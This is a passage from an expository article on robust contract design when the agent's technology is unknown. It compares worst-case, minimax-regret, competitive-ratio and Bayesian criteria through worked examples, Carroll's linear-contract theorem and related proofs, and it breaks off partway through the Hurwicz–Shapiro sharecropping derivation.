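# Worst-case, minimax-regret and Bayesian criteria for contracts when the agent's technology is unknown

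## The contract problem and the criteria for solving it

Contract theory studies how one party can use payment to influence the behaviour of another whom it cannot observe. In the basic model, a principal owns a project, and an agent chooses how to do the work and bears its cost. The principal sees only the output, so her payment can depend only on that. Economists call the resulting conflict moral hazard, since the agent acts in his own interest and bears the cost of work that rewards the principal. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a brand that pays a social media influencer, and the newer example of an AI agent that writes marketing content. Customers now usually pay for such systems by the token or by subscription, but a contract could tie payment to profit or audience engagement instead.

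In the usual model, the principal cannot see which action the agent takes, but she knows every action available to him, along with its cost and likely output. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, point out that principals often lack this knowledge in practice. The responses they list include learning through repeated contracting, putting probabilities on what the agent might be able to do, and looking for a contract that performs well whatever he can do. A principal who must write a single contract now can use only the last two, and there is more than one way to define performing well.

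### The model

The model comes from Carroll (2015), *Robustness and Linear Contracts*. An action is a pair $(F, c)$, where $F$ is a probability distribution over output $y$ and $c$ is the cost to the agent. The model doesn't describe what the agent physically does, because only output and cost affect payoffs. A technology $A$ is a set of actions. The agent knows his technology. The principal knows only that it contains a set of actions $A_0$, the known technology, and may contain others.

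The principal first offers a contract $w$, which sets a payment $w(y)$ for each level of output $y$. Given the contract and his technology, the agent then picks the action that maximizes his expected payment minus his cost, $E_F[w(y)] - c$. After output appears, the principal pays the agent $w(y)$ and keeps $y - w(y)$. Under a linear contract, $w(y) = \alpha y$, the agent gets a fixed share $\alpha$ of output.

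Both parties are risk-neutral. They care only about the expected amount of money, so a sure 50 is worth the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Payments also obey limited liability, so $w(y)$ is never negative. Without this rule, the principal could sell the project to the agent, charging him a fixed fee and letting him keep all the output. If she knows he can take an action that yields 100 at a cost of 16, she can set the fee at 84, and he will accept because he can at least break even. This would solve the contract problem, since she would get 84 whatever other actions he has. Limited liability rules out this sale because an agent who produced nothing would owe her 84.

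Two smaller assumptions matter later. First, when several actions are equally good for the agent, he takes the one the principal likes best. A slightly larger share would make him strictly prefer that action. Second, no action has a negative cost. Carroll notes that the model can allow for small private benefits but does not suit cases where the agent might gain a great deal from a bad action, for instance by stealing the output.

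### Hidden effort and unknown technology

A principal who cannot see the agent's effort may still know his technology. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018) sets out the textbook case, in which the agent chooses between high and low effort and the principal knows the distribution of output under each, but cannot see which he chooses. For any contract, she can work out which level he will prefer, because she can make the same calculation he does. If she wants high effort, she finds the cheapest contract that makes it worth his while, and then she knows he will work hard. With risk-neutral parties, limited liability and two effort levels, that contract pays him only for a single output, the one whose probability under high effort is largest relative to its probability under low effort. Hidden effort may cost her money, but she can still predict what the agent will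 do.

When the agent's technology is unknown, the principal cannot predict how he will respond to a contract, because his best action may be one she has never thought of. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) separates this uncertainty from her inability to observe his action. It treats the agent's whole list of output distributions and costs as his private type, and the principal observes neither the type nor the action. Even if she could observe which action he took, she would still not know, when writing the contract, which actions were available to him.

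Carroll's model therefore contains two sorts of uncertainty. Each action produces output with known probabilities, but the principal assigns no probabilities to which actions are available to the agent. Decision theorists call this second sort ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that one does not describe by a single probability distribution. To justify this distinction, Carroll suggests that the risk in a given action depends on physical events that may be fairly familiar, while technologies are too abstract for the principal to reason about in probabilities. He concedes that the axioms behind worst-case choice do not by themselves explain why the ambiguity should be about the technology and not the output.

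### An example with three technologies

A small example shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. All outputs in it are certain, so an action is just an output and a cost. The principal knows that the agent can do nothing (output 0, cost 0) or take the known action (output 100, cost 16). She considers three technologies possible:

- T1 contains only these two actions.
- T2 contains them and a shortcut, with output 50 and cost 0.
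- T3 contains them and a breakthrough, with output 500 and cost 112.

Suppose the principal offers a linear contract that gives the agent a share of 0.24. In T2, he gets 24 − 16 = 8 from the known action and 12 − 0 = 12 from the shortcut, so he takes the shortcut and the principal keeps 76% of 50, or 38. In T3, he gets 8 from the known action and 120 − 112 = 8 from the breakthrough. He breaks ties in the principal's favor, so he takes the breakthrough and she keeps 76% of 500, or 380. If the share is 0.32 instead, the known action gives him 32 − 16 = 16 in T2 and the shortcut also gives him 16. He takes the known action, and her payoff in T2 rises from 38 to 68, although she pays out a larger share.

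The same comparison fills in the rest of the table, which shows the principal's payoff.

| Agent's share | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 84 | 42 | 84 |
| 0.24 | 76 | 38 | 380 |
| 0.32 | 68 | 68 | 340 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 60 | 300 |

These shares are the points at which the agent switches actions. Dütting and colleagues draw the agent's payoff from each action as a straight line that rises with his share, with a slope equal to that action's output. He always takes the action whose line is highest. Between two crossings his choice stays the same, so a larger share only costs the principal money. At a crossing he moves to a more productive action, and her payoff can jump. Here the known action overtakes doing nothing at 16/100 = 0.16, the breakthrough overtakes the known action at (112 − 16)/(500 − 100) = 0.24, and the known action overtakes the shortcut at 16/(100 − 50) = 0.32. Any share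 between two of these values gives the principal no more, in any technology, than the crossing just below it. A share of zero yields her 0, 50 and 0 in the three technologies, which is less in each case than a share of 0.32 yields.

The table includes the share 0.40 because it has the best guarantee when the principal allows for every technology that contains the known action, not just the three considered here. It is not a crossing, and it is worse than 0.32 in all three technologies.

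The restriction to linear contracts matters here because the list of technologies is so short. The principal could pay 16 for an output of exactly 100 and nothing for any other output, and she would earn 84 in T1, T2 and T3. But this contract does badly if the agent also has an action that costs nothing and produces 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. He expects 0.16 from that action and a net payoff of zero from the known one, so he takes it, and the principal's expected payoff drops to 0.84. Carroll proved that when the unknown actions may be anything, some linear contract gives the best guarantee.

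### Four ways to rank contracts

The table has a number for each contract under each technology. To choose a contract, the principal has to reduce each contract's row to a single number. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) describes the general problem as that of a planner who knows the welfare each choice would bring in each possible state of the world but does not know the true state, and so needs some function of the choices alone to maximise. $V(\alpha, A)$ denotes the principal's payoff from share $\alpha$ when the technology is $A$.

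The max-min criterion goes by the worst entry in the row. The guarantee of a contract is the lowest expected payoff it gives the principal over all the technologies she considers possible, and she chooses the contract with the highest guarantee:

$$\max_{\alpha} \min_{A} V(\alpha, A).$$

The guarantees of the four shares, from 0.16 up to 0.40, are 42, 38, 68 and 60. The principal chooses 0.32.

The minimax-regret criterion compares each entry with what was possible in that technology. The benchmark $B(A)$ is what the principal could have earned had she known the technology, taken here as the payoff of the best linear contract for it, though other benchmarks are possible. It is the highest number in each column: 84 in T1, 68 in T2 and 380 in T3. Regret is the benchmark minus what the contract earns, and the principal makes the largest regret as small as she can:

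$$\min_{\alpha} \max_{A} \left[ B(A) - V(\alpha, A) \right].$$

*Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) uses the same definition for a principal who knows the agent's actions but not their costs. In the example, a share of 0.24 leaves regrets of 8, 30 and 0, so its largest regret is 30. A share of 0.32 leaves regrets of 16, 0 and 40, so its largest is 40. The principal minimizes the largest regret and so chooses 0.24, although that contract has the lowest guarantee of the four.

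The competitive ratio measures the shortfall as a proportion. It is the lowest fraction of the benchmark that a contract earns over all possible technologies, and the principal wants it as high as possible:

$$\max_{\alpha} \min_{A} \frac{V(\alpha, A)}{B(A)}.$$

At 0.32 the fractions are 68/84, 68/68 and 340/380, the lowest of which is about 0.81. At 0.24 the lowest is 38/68, or about 0.56, again because of the shortcut. So the principal chooses 0.32, as she does under max-min, though T1 is now the only worst case. Carroll's survey traces this criterion to Hurwicz and Shapiro in 1978, who studied an agent with quadratic effort costs of unknown size. The surplus in their model could be arbitrarily small, so no contract could guarantee any profit, but paying the agent half the output gave the best guaranteed fraction.

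The Bayesian criterion needs one more ingredient, a prior $p$ that gives each technology a probability. The principal then maximises her expected payoff:

$$\max_{\alpha} \sum_{A} p(A)\, V(\alpha, A).$$

If she is nearly sure of T1 she chooses 0.16, if of T2, 0.32, and if of T3, 0.24. No prior leads her to choose 0.40. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023), which deals with an agent whose set of available projects is unknown, describes the Bayesian principal as one who minimises expected regret. This is equivalent to maximising expected payoff, because the benchmark does not depend on the contract. Regret leads to different choices only when the principal minimises maximum regret.

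| Agent's share | Guarantee | Largest regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 42 | 296 | 0.22 |
| 0.24 | 38 | **30** | 0.56 |
| 0.32 | **68** | 40 | **0.81** |
| 0.40 | 60 | 80 | 0.71 |

### Where the criteria part company

In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) observes that the three prior-free rules generally select different mechanisms because they protect against different losses. He considers a seller with one item and one buyer, whose value for it lies between 1 and an upper limit, say 100. Under max-min, the seller charges 1 and always sells, but may miss out on 99. To minimise the largest regret, she draws a random price that is never below about 37. This keeps her regret to at most about 37, but a buyer with a lower value pays her nothing. For the best competitive ratio, she spreads the random price over the whole range. She then collects about 18%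 of the buyer's value on average, whatever that value is, but her regret can reach 82.

The max-min seller thus guards against a market where there is little to earn, and the minimax-regret seller against one where there is a lot. The contract example is much the same. Removing T3, the technology with the breakthrough, leaves the max-min choice at 0.32 but moves the minimax-regret choice there too, with a largest regret of only 16. Removing T2 instead lowers the max-min choice to 0.16 and leaves the minimax-regret choice at 0.24. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, criticise both rules for this. They study a buyer who does not know a supplier's costs, and find that the max-min rule depends on the least favourable case the buyer considers possible, while the regret rule is fitted to the most favourable one. A mistake about which extreme cases to include can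 therefore change the answer. They prefer the competitive ratio, which does not depend on the scale of the problem.

The competitive ratio depends on where the principal's payoff is set to zero. Suppose she also collects 1,000 from some unrelated source, whatever the agent does, and counts it in her payoff. The competitive ratio of the 0.32 contract becomes 1,340/1,380, about 0.9710, and that of the 0.24 contract becomes 1,038/1,068, about 0.9719. Her choice under this criterion switches to 0.24, although nothing about the agent has changed. Her choices under the other three criteria stay the same. Hartline replies that zero has a natural meaning in the applications he reviews, which is that no trade takes place. The same reply seems fair for a contract whose alternative is not to hire the agent.

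The three prior-free rules are also more closely related than their definitions suggest. Bergemann and colleagues cite a formula from Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes that contains them all. In the notation used here it is

$$\max_{\alpha} \min_{A} \left[ V(\alpha, A) - \lambda B(A) \right],$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the benchmark disappears and the rule is max-min. At $\lambda = 1$ it is minimax regret. The competitive ratio is the value of $\lambda$ at which the whole expression comes to zero, about 0.81 in the example. The share 0.32 remains the best choice from $\lambda = 0$ up to about 0.97. Only a principal who counts nearly the whole of the benchmark against herself moves to 0.24.

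So two principals could agree on every number in the payoff table and still sign different contracts. Carroll writes in his survey that the right criterion is "whichever one expresses useful insights", and that it can vary by application. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it isn't much use to a principal who has to sign a contract. It leaves open what could make one of these rules the right one when the facts in the table don't settle the matter.

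## Finding the contract with the best worst case

With three technologies to consider, the principal could apply the max-min criterion using a table. She will rarely have such a list, because the actions that ought to worry her are the ones she hasn't thought of. Carroll shows how she can instead specify only the known technology $A_0$ and allow for every technology that contains it. In the running example, $A_0$ consists of doing nothing and the known action, which has output 100 and cost 16. The agent may also have any other actions, with any distribution of output and any nonnegative cost.

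If $V(w, A)$ is the principal's expected payoff from a contract $w$ of any shape under technology $A$, the guarantee of $w$ is

$$V(w) = \inf_{A \supseteq A_0} V(w, A).$$

Choosing a contract by its worst case is like playing against an opponent, Nature, who sees the contract and then picks the technology that is worst for the principal. No contract could guarantee anything if Nature's power were unlimited, so Nature can add actions to $A_0$ but cannot remove any, and the agent still chooses whatever suits him best.

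### What a linear contract guarantees

*A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) gives an example in which a contract pays the agent a quarter of output. The principal knows that the agent has some action that would bring him an expected payoff of at least 1,500, so his expected payoff will be at least that much whatever else he can do. She keeps three times what she pays him, so her expected payoff is at least 4,500.

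The general argument rests on the same two facts. One is that extra actions cannot hurt the agent, since he can ignore them. Let $U_0(w)$ be the most he can get from the known technology under contract $w$, that is, the largest value of $E_F[w(y)] - c$ among the actions in $A_0$. Whatever his true technology, the action $(F, c)$ that he chooses must satisfy

$$E_F[w(y)] \;\ge\; E_F[w(y)] - c \;\ge\; U_0(w).$$

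The other fact is that a linear contract makes the two parties' shares of output proportional. For every unit the principal pays out, she keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Combining the two,

$$E_F[y - w(y)] \;=\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,E_F[w(y)] \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U_0(w).$$

With a share of 0.40, the agent can get 40 − 16 = 24 from the known action, so his expected pay is at least 24 whatever action he chooses. The principal keeps 1.5 times what she pays him, so her expected payoff is at least 36.

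A linear contract guarantees the principal a minimum payoff, but an unknown action that benefits the agent can still leave the principal worse off. In the example, with a share of 0.24, the shortcut (output 50, cost 0) raises the agent's payoff from 8 to 12 and cuts the principal's from 76 to 38. The guaranteed minimum at that share is 8 × 0.76/0.24, or about 25.3. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review, is therefore wrong to explain Carroll's result by saying that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal.

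### The worst technology

Nature can push the principal all the way down to this floor. The argument above has slack in it only if the agent's action is costly or pays him more than $U_0(w)$. So Nature adds a costless action that pays him just enough to tempt him. If the known action has mean output $E$ and cost $c$, it is worth $\alpha E - c$ to the agent, and a costless action matches that when its mean output is

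$$\frac{\alpha E - c}{\alpha} = E - \frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

With a share of 0.40, this comes to 100 − 40 = 60. An agent who could produce 60 for free would get 24, the same as from the known action, and the principal would keep 36.

If the costless action yields exactly 60, the agent is indifferent. He breaks ties in the principal's favor, so he takes the known action, which leaves her 60. If the costless action yields 60.1, he strictly prefers it and she gets 36.06. Her payoff can therefore come arbitrarily close to 36 without reaching it. For this reason, Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, describes the worst case as a sequence of technologies in which the extra action's mean output approaches 60 from above. If the agent broke ties against her instead, a single technology would attain the worst case, and the guarantee of each positive share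 would be unchanged.

The next table applies this to the four shares from the running example and to a share of 0.50. The last column gives the guarantee when the principal considers only T1, T2 and T3.

| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from known action | Output of worst costless action | Guarantee, all technologies | Guarantee, three technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
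| 0.24 | 8 | 33.3 | 25.3 | 38 |
| 0.32 | 16 | 50 | 34 | **68** |
| 0.40 | 24 | 60 | **36** | 60 |
| 0.50 | 34 | 68 | 34 | 50 |

The share of 0.16 does worst because it just covers the agent's cost. He gains nothing from the known action, so he would switch to a costless action even if it produced almost nothing.

### The square-root formula

The best share balances two effects. A larger share makes the known action more attractive, so Nature has to offer a more productive shortcut to tempt the agent away from it. But the principal keeps less of whatever he produces. Her guarantee is the product of the two,

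$$(1-\alpha)\left(E - \frac{c}{\alpha}\right) = E + c - \alpha E - \frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $c/\alpha^2 - E$, which is zero at

$$\alpha^* = \sqrt{c/E}.$$

Substituting this share back in gives a guarantee of

$$E + c - 2\sqrt{cE} = \left(\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{c}\right)^2.$$

In the example, the share is √(16/100) = 0.40 and the guarantee is (10 − 4)² = 36. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) uses the same formula for a principal who hires the agent repeatedly. If his technology is independent across periods, she maximizes her overall guarantee by offering this contract in every period.

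If the principal knows several actions, she builds the contract around the one with the largest $\sqrt{E} - \sqrt{c}$, which need not be the one that creates the most surplus. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two known actions. One yields 4 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 3, and the other yields 1.25 for free. Because the contract must guard against unknown shortcuts, the costly action guarantees the principal only (2 − 1)² = 1, while the free one guarantees 1.25. The best worst-case contract therefore pays the agent nothing, even though the costly action creates more than twice as much surplus.

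### Why the answer is no longer 0.32

The guarantee of 68 at a share of 0.32 depended on the principal knowing exactly how productive the shortcut was, because that share was only just large enough to keep the agent from taking it. If the shortcut's output were 51 instead of 50, it would bring him 16.32, against 16 from the known action. He would take it, and her payoff would drop to 34.68, about half the guarantee.

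A share of 0.40 protects her against every costless shortcut with an output up to 60. If a shortcut produces more than that, the agent takes it instead of the known action, but she still keeps 60% of its output. However, a share of 0.40 gives her a lower payoff than 0.32 under all three technologies on the original list.

The guarantee would still fall from 68 to 36 if the principal allowed for at most one action beyond those in $A_0$. Carroll points out that the results would be the same in this case, because the agent takes only one action. But the extra action must be free to vary widely, and the argument would fail if the principal knew that it was close to a known one. Carroll also concedes that it is unrealistic to let the agent produce large outputs at no cost, and proves that a linear contract remains optimal when the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of mean output.

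### Why no other contract does better

So far the principal has compared only linear contracts, but she could also pay bonuses for reaching a target, cap the agent's pay, or write something more complicated. Carroll proved that no deterministic contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. Kambhampati and colleagues give a short proof using linear programming.

Let the possible outputs be $0 = y_1 < \dots < y_n$, and let $w_i$ be the payment for output $y_i$. Nature needs only one new action, with output probabilities $\pi_i$ and cost $c$, and it must be at least as good for the agent as anything in $A_0$. So Nature solves

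$$V(w) = \min_{\pi,\, c \,\ge\, 0} \; \sum_i \pi_i (y_i - w_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i w_i - c \ge U_0(w), \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1.$$

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual of this one is

$$V(w) = \max_{\lambda \ge 0,\; \mu} \; \lambda U_0(w) + \mu \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i - w_i \ge \lambda w_i + \mu \ \text{ for every } i.$$

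The constraint requires that, at every output, the principal keeps at least a linear function of what she pays. Any $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that satisfy it give a lower bound on her expected payoff, by the same argument as for linear contracts. The agent's expected payment is at least $U_0(w)$, so the principal's expected payoff is at least $\lambda U_0(w) + \mu$. Because the two programs have the same value, the best such bound equals her guarantee, even for a complicated contract.

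Now take the best $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for some contract $w$, and raise each payment until the constraint holds with equality:

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{y_i - \mu}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The new contract pays at least as much as the old one at every output, so the agent can get at least as much from the known technology as before. The same $\lambda$ and $\mu$ still satisfy the constraint. Therefore

$$V(\hat{w}) \;\ge\; \lambda U_0(\hat{w}) + \mu \;\ge\; \lambda U_0(w) + \mu \;=\; V(w).$$

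Raising the agent's pay has not lowered the principal's guarantee. The new contract is a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of output plus a fixed payment of $-\mu/(1+\lambda)$. The fixed payment cannot be negative, since the constraint at zero output gives $\mu \le -(1+\lambda)w_1 \le 0$. The agent gets this payment whatever happens, so it doesn't affect what he does, and the principal can drop it and save the money. The remaining contract is linear and has a guarantee at least as high as that of $w$, whatever $w$ she started from.

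Carroll's own proof makes the same argument with a graph that has expected output on the horizontal axis and expected payment on the vertical axis. A contract is a set of points, one for each output, and an action that mixes outputs is a point in the region they enclose. Suppose the principal in the running example pays 30 for an output of exactly 100 and nothing otherwise. The agent can get 30 − 16 = 14 from the known action, so he will accept only points with an expected payment of at least 14. The worst of these for the principal is the leftmost point at height 14, where the agent produces 100 with probability 14/30 and 0 otherwise. Expected output is 46.7 and the expected payment is 14, so she keeps 32.7.

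The line that touches the region at this point runs from the origin through an output of 100 and a payment of 30. As a contract, it gives the agent 30% of output. It pays him the same for the known action as the bonus did, so he still demands 14, and the principal's guarantee is 14 × 0.7/0.3, again 32.7. Kambhampati and colleagues remark that the two proofs are the same at a deeper level, since linear-programming duality is equivalent to the theorem about separating lines that Carroll uses.

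### When the linear contract is the only optimum

The bonus in that example did exactly as well as the matching share, and this is not a coincidence. A bonus of 40 for an output of exactly 100 guarantees the principal 36, the same as the optimal share of 0.40. So in the running example the best linear contract is optimal, but the bonus does equally well in the worst case.

The tie arises because the known action always produces exactly 100. Moving from the bonus to the share raises the payment at other outputs, but the known action never produces them, so an agent who takes it gains nothing from the change. Carroll shows that every optimal contract is linear under a full-support condition, which requires each known action, apart from doing nothing at no cost, to give every possible output a positive probability.

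Suppose the possible outputs are 0, 100 and 200, and the known action produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its mean is still 100 and its cost 16, so a share of 0.40 still guarantees 36. But the agent now collects a bonus for exactly 100 only 80% of the time, and the best such bonus guarantees about 24.4. Real work rarely produces the same output every time, so this case, in which the linear contract is strictly better, is probably the more relevant one.

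### What the theorem depends on

Some changes to the model barely alter the result. If the agent requires a minimum expected payoff, some linear contract is still optimal. The principal does better to meet this requirement with a larger share of output and no fixed payment, because a larger share improves his incentives. If the law requires her to pay a minimum wage whatever the output, the optimal contract is that wage plus a share of output.

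Walton and Carroll looked for the general conditions behind the result. They dropped the single agent and considered a principal who contracts with any kind of counterparty, such as a firm with its own staff. They found two properties that together make linear contracts optimal:

- *Richness*: if the counterparty might respond to a contract with some distribution of output, it might also respond with any other distribution that has the same mean and brings it a higher expected payment.
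- *Responsiveness*: suppose a new contract raises the expected payment for every distribution the counterparty might have chosen, and lowers it for one it would not have chosen. Then it still does not choose that one.

Under Richness, more complicated contracts fail because whoever is being paid can rearrange output to exploit any bump in the payment schedule. The case for linear contracts also depends on Responsiveness, which concerns how the other side reacts to incentives, as well as on how little the principal knows. Walton and Carroll consider a principal who hires a supervisor, who in turn hires the agent. A linear contract gives the principal the best guarantee if the supervisor fully knows the agent's technology, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal but still guards against further unknown actions. If the supervisor knows no more than the principal and also chooses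 for the worst case, Responsiveness fails and a linear contract may not be optimal.

### Menus of contracts

The worst technology for a given share is often a good one for the principal if she knows about it in advance. Suppose the agent can produce 61 at no cost. With a share of 0.40 he does so, and she keeps 36.6. If she had known, she could have paid him nothing and kept all 61, since he would have done the costless work anyway. Carroll proves more generally that whenever the best linear contract pays a positive share, the principal could get at least a fixed amount more than its guarantee in every technology if she could fit the contract to the technology.

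Carroll shows that the principal can't raise the guarantee by offering several contracts and letting the agent, who knows his technology, reveal what he can do through his choice. Take any menu, and let $w_0$ be the contract that an agent with only the known technology $A_0$ would pick from it. If $w_0$ alone had a lower guarantee than the menu, Nature could add an action to $A_0$ that the agent would take under $w_0$ and that would leave the principal with less than the menu guarantees.

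If the principal offers the whole menu to an agent who has this extra action, he takes it, because under $w_0$ it brings him more than the known actions could under any contract on the menu. He may choose a different contract, but only one that pays him at least as much for this action as $w_0$ does. The principal therefore gets no more than she would under $w_0$, which is less than the menu was assumed to guarantee. This contradiction means that $w_0$ alone is at least as good as the menu.

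The proof does not cover lotteries over contracts, and Kambhampati showed that these can raise the guarantee if Nature has to pick the technology before the draw.

### The best linear contract for the known technology

Economists often assume that the principal knows the whole technology and then restrict her to linear contracts to keep the mathematics manageable. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice. The theorem supports a linear contract with a particular share, which generally differs from the best share when $A_0$ is the whole technology.

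In the running example, the best share for the known technology alone is 0.16. This contract guarantees the principal nothing, even though it is simple and has the form that the theorem recommends. The max-min share of 0.40 earns her 60 under the known technology instead of 84, so protection from unknown actions costs her 24 if there turn out to be none.

### When only the distributions are unknown

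*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) studies another model in which the best linear contract for the known actions also has the best worst case. The principal knows every action the agent can take, along with its cost and mean output, but she doesn't know how output varies around that mean. She judges a contract by its worst case over all distributions with those means.

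Under a linear contract, both parties' expected payoffs depend on the output distribution only through its mean, so not knowing the rest of the distribution doesn't affect them. If the agent's only productive action has a mean output of 100 and a cost of 16, a share of 0.16 earns the principal an expected 84 whatever the distribution. Paying 16 only for an output of exactly 100 is much less safe, because the mean of 100 might come from a 20% chance of 500 and an 80% chance of nothing. The agent would then never be paid and so would not do the work.

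Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, explains why no contract has a better worst case than a linear one when output is a single number. Suppose every action produces either nothing or the largest possible output, with probabilities that give the right mean. Then only the payments for those two outputs matter, so the contract works exactly like the straight line that joins them. That line performs equally well under every distribution with the same means, so the original contract's worst case cannot be better than the line's. If the line slopes upward, the principal can drop any fixed payment, as before, which leaves a contract that pays the agent a share of output. If it slopes downward, she does at least as well by paying nothing.

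With several tasks and a separate measure of output for each, there is no longer a single pair of extremes to use. Zuo extends the result to this case using the concave envelope of the contract, which is the highest expected payment the agent could obtain for each vector of mean outputs. There is always some action at which a flat surface touches this envelope from above and defines a contract that gives the agent a reason to choose that action. This new contract is at least as good as the original in the worst case. It pays a fixed rate for each measure of output, plus a constant that the principal can again remove.

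Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen consider their assumptions more natural than Carroll's, under which the principal knows some actions completely and others not at all. Partial knowledge of every action does sound more like ordinary business, but it assumes away the difficulty for a principal who worries about what the agent might be able to do. Once she can list every action with its cost and mean output, she knows everything about the technology that affects a linear contract. She can then safely offer a share of 0.16, which would guarantee her nothing if the agent had even one action missing from her list.

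## Finding the contract with the least regret

A principal who uses the max-min criterion and allows for every technology offers a share of 0.40 to protect herself from unproductive shortcuts. The breakthrough in T3 does not affect her choice, since it can only raise her payoff above the guarantee. It matters a great deal under the minimax-regret criterion, because if the agent could have produced 500 and her contract gave him no reason to, the profit she missed counts as regret.

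To find the contract with the least regret, she settles on a benchmark, works out each contract's regret technology by technology, and offers the contract whose largest regret is smallest. With the best linear contract as the benchmark, the running example has these regrets:

| Agent's share | Regret in T1 | Regret in T2 | Regret in T3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 26 | 296 | 296 |
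| 0.24 | 8 | 30 | 0 | **30** |
| 0.32 | 16 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 24 | 8 | 80 | 80 |

A share can be too high or too low. At 0.32, the principal's largest regret comes from overpaying. An agent with the breakthrough would have used it for a share of 0.24, so she gives away an extra 8% of 500. At 0.24, her largest regret comes from underpaying. An agent with the shortcut abandons the known action, and the principal earns 38 when a share of 0.32 would have earned her 68. Raising the share reduces the regret from underpaying but increases the regret from overpaying, so she looks for the share that comes closest to balancing them.

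### Regret when the agent may have any technology

The principal can also compute her regret over every technology that contains the known one, as she did for the guarantee. She now needs an upper limit $Y$ on the mean output of any action, because without one every linear contract would have infinite regret.

The principal's regret from overpaying is greatest if the agent can produce $Y$ for free. She could then have paid him nothing and kept all of $Y$, so giving him a share of $\alpha$ leaves her with a regret of $\alpha Y$.

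The principal loses the most from paying too little when the agent has two unknown actions. One is the costless shortcut from the previous section, with a mean output just above $E - c/\alpha$, which he prefers to the known action. The other is a breakthrough with output $Y$, which costs him just enough that he declines it at a share of $\alpha$ but would accept it at a slightly higher share. If she had known about these actions, she could have kept nearly $(1-\alpha)Y$, but she keeps only about $(1-\alpha)(E - c/\alpha)$.

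Nothing else Nature can do is worse. If the best share for the true technology is $\alpha$ or less, the agent would have produced no more under it than he does now, so her regret is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of his output. If the best share is larger than $\alpha$, the benchmark is below $(1-\alpha)Y$, and she still has her guarantee. For any share that covers the cost of the known action, her largest regret is therefore

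$$\max\left\{\alpha Y,\;\; (1-\alpha)\left(Y - E + \frac{c}{\alpha}\right)\right\}.$$

She minimizes this by making the two terms equal. In the running example, with $E = 100$ and $c = 16$, a limit of 500 gives a share of about 0.46 and a regret of 232. The share is 0.33 if she is sure that no action can produce more than 100, and 0.48 if the limit is 1,000. As $Y$ grows, the known action matters less and she ends up weighing $\alpha Y$ against $(1-\alpha)Y$, so the share approaches one half.

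So the minimax-regret share can be lower than the max-min share, as it was with three technologies (0.24 against 0.32), or higher, as it is here (0.46 against 0.40). It also depends on $Y$, which the principal may have little basis for choosing.

The competitive ratio depends even more on the limit. By the same reasoning, the lowest fraction of the benchmark that a share of $\alpha$ earns is the smaller of $1-\alpha$ and $(E - c/\alpha)/Y$. With a limit of 500, the principal's best choice is to give the agent 84% of output, which guarantees her only 16% of the benchmark. A higher limit pushes the agent's share closer to 100%. A useful ratio guarantee evidently requires the principal to know more about the agent's costs than she does in Carroll's model.

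### Why a landlord might take half

Economists were computing such ratios long before the recent work on robust contracts. Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, consider a landlord and a sharecropper. The sharecropper can produce any output $y$ at a cost of $ay^2$. The landlord knows the form of this cost but not the value of $a$, which is smaller for more productive sharecroppers.

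If the worker keeps a share $k$, he maximizes $ky - ay^2$ and produces $k/2a$. The landlord then earns

$$(1-k)\,\frac{k}{2a} = \frac{k(1-k)}{2a},$$

which is highest at $k = 1/2$, whatever $a$ may be. Among linear contracts the landlord doesn't need a criterion at all, because the half share is the best one for every worker. It earns him $1/8a$.

The landlord needs a way to compare contracts when he considers other kinds of reward, since some of them earn more than the half share from some workers and less from others. A landlord who knew $a$ could do much better than the $1/8a$ he earns from the half share. Output minus cost, $y - ay^2$, peaks at $1/4a$ when output is $1/2a$. He could demand that output, pay the worker slightly more than his cost, and keep almost the whole surplus. Hurwicz and Shapiro use $1/4a$ as the benchmark, so the half share earns exactly half the benchmark for every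 $a$.

The max-min criterion does not help the landlord choose, since every contract guarantees him only zero. Measuring regret as a difference fails too, because the regret of the half share is then $1/(8a)$, which grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero. Hurwicz and Shapiro use a ratio instead, so $a$ cancels out. They still think of the result as a form of regret, and in the published article (1978) they call the even split the "maximin (regret) solution".

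Their main theorem says that no other reward secures as much as half the benchmark. The competing rewards may include bonuses, thresholds, kinks and jumps, as long as the worker never gets less than nothing or more than he produces. For a smooth reward the argument is short. Suppose the worker keeps $p(y)$ when he produces $y$. He picks the output at which his marginal reward equals his marginal cost, so $p'(y) = 2ay$. The landlord keeps $y - p(y)$, and as a fraction of the benchmark this is

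$$4a\,[\,y - p(y)\,] = 2p'(y)\left[1 - \frac{p(y)}{y}\right].$$

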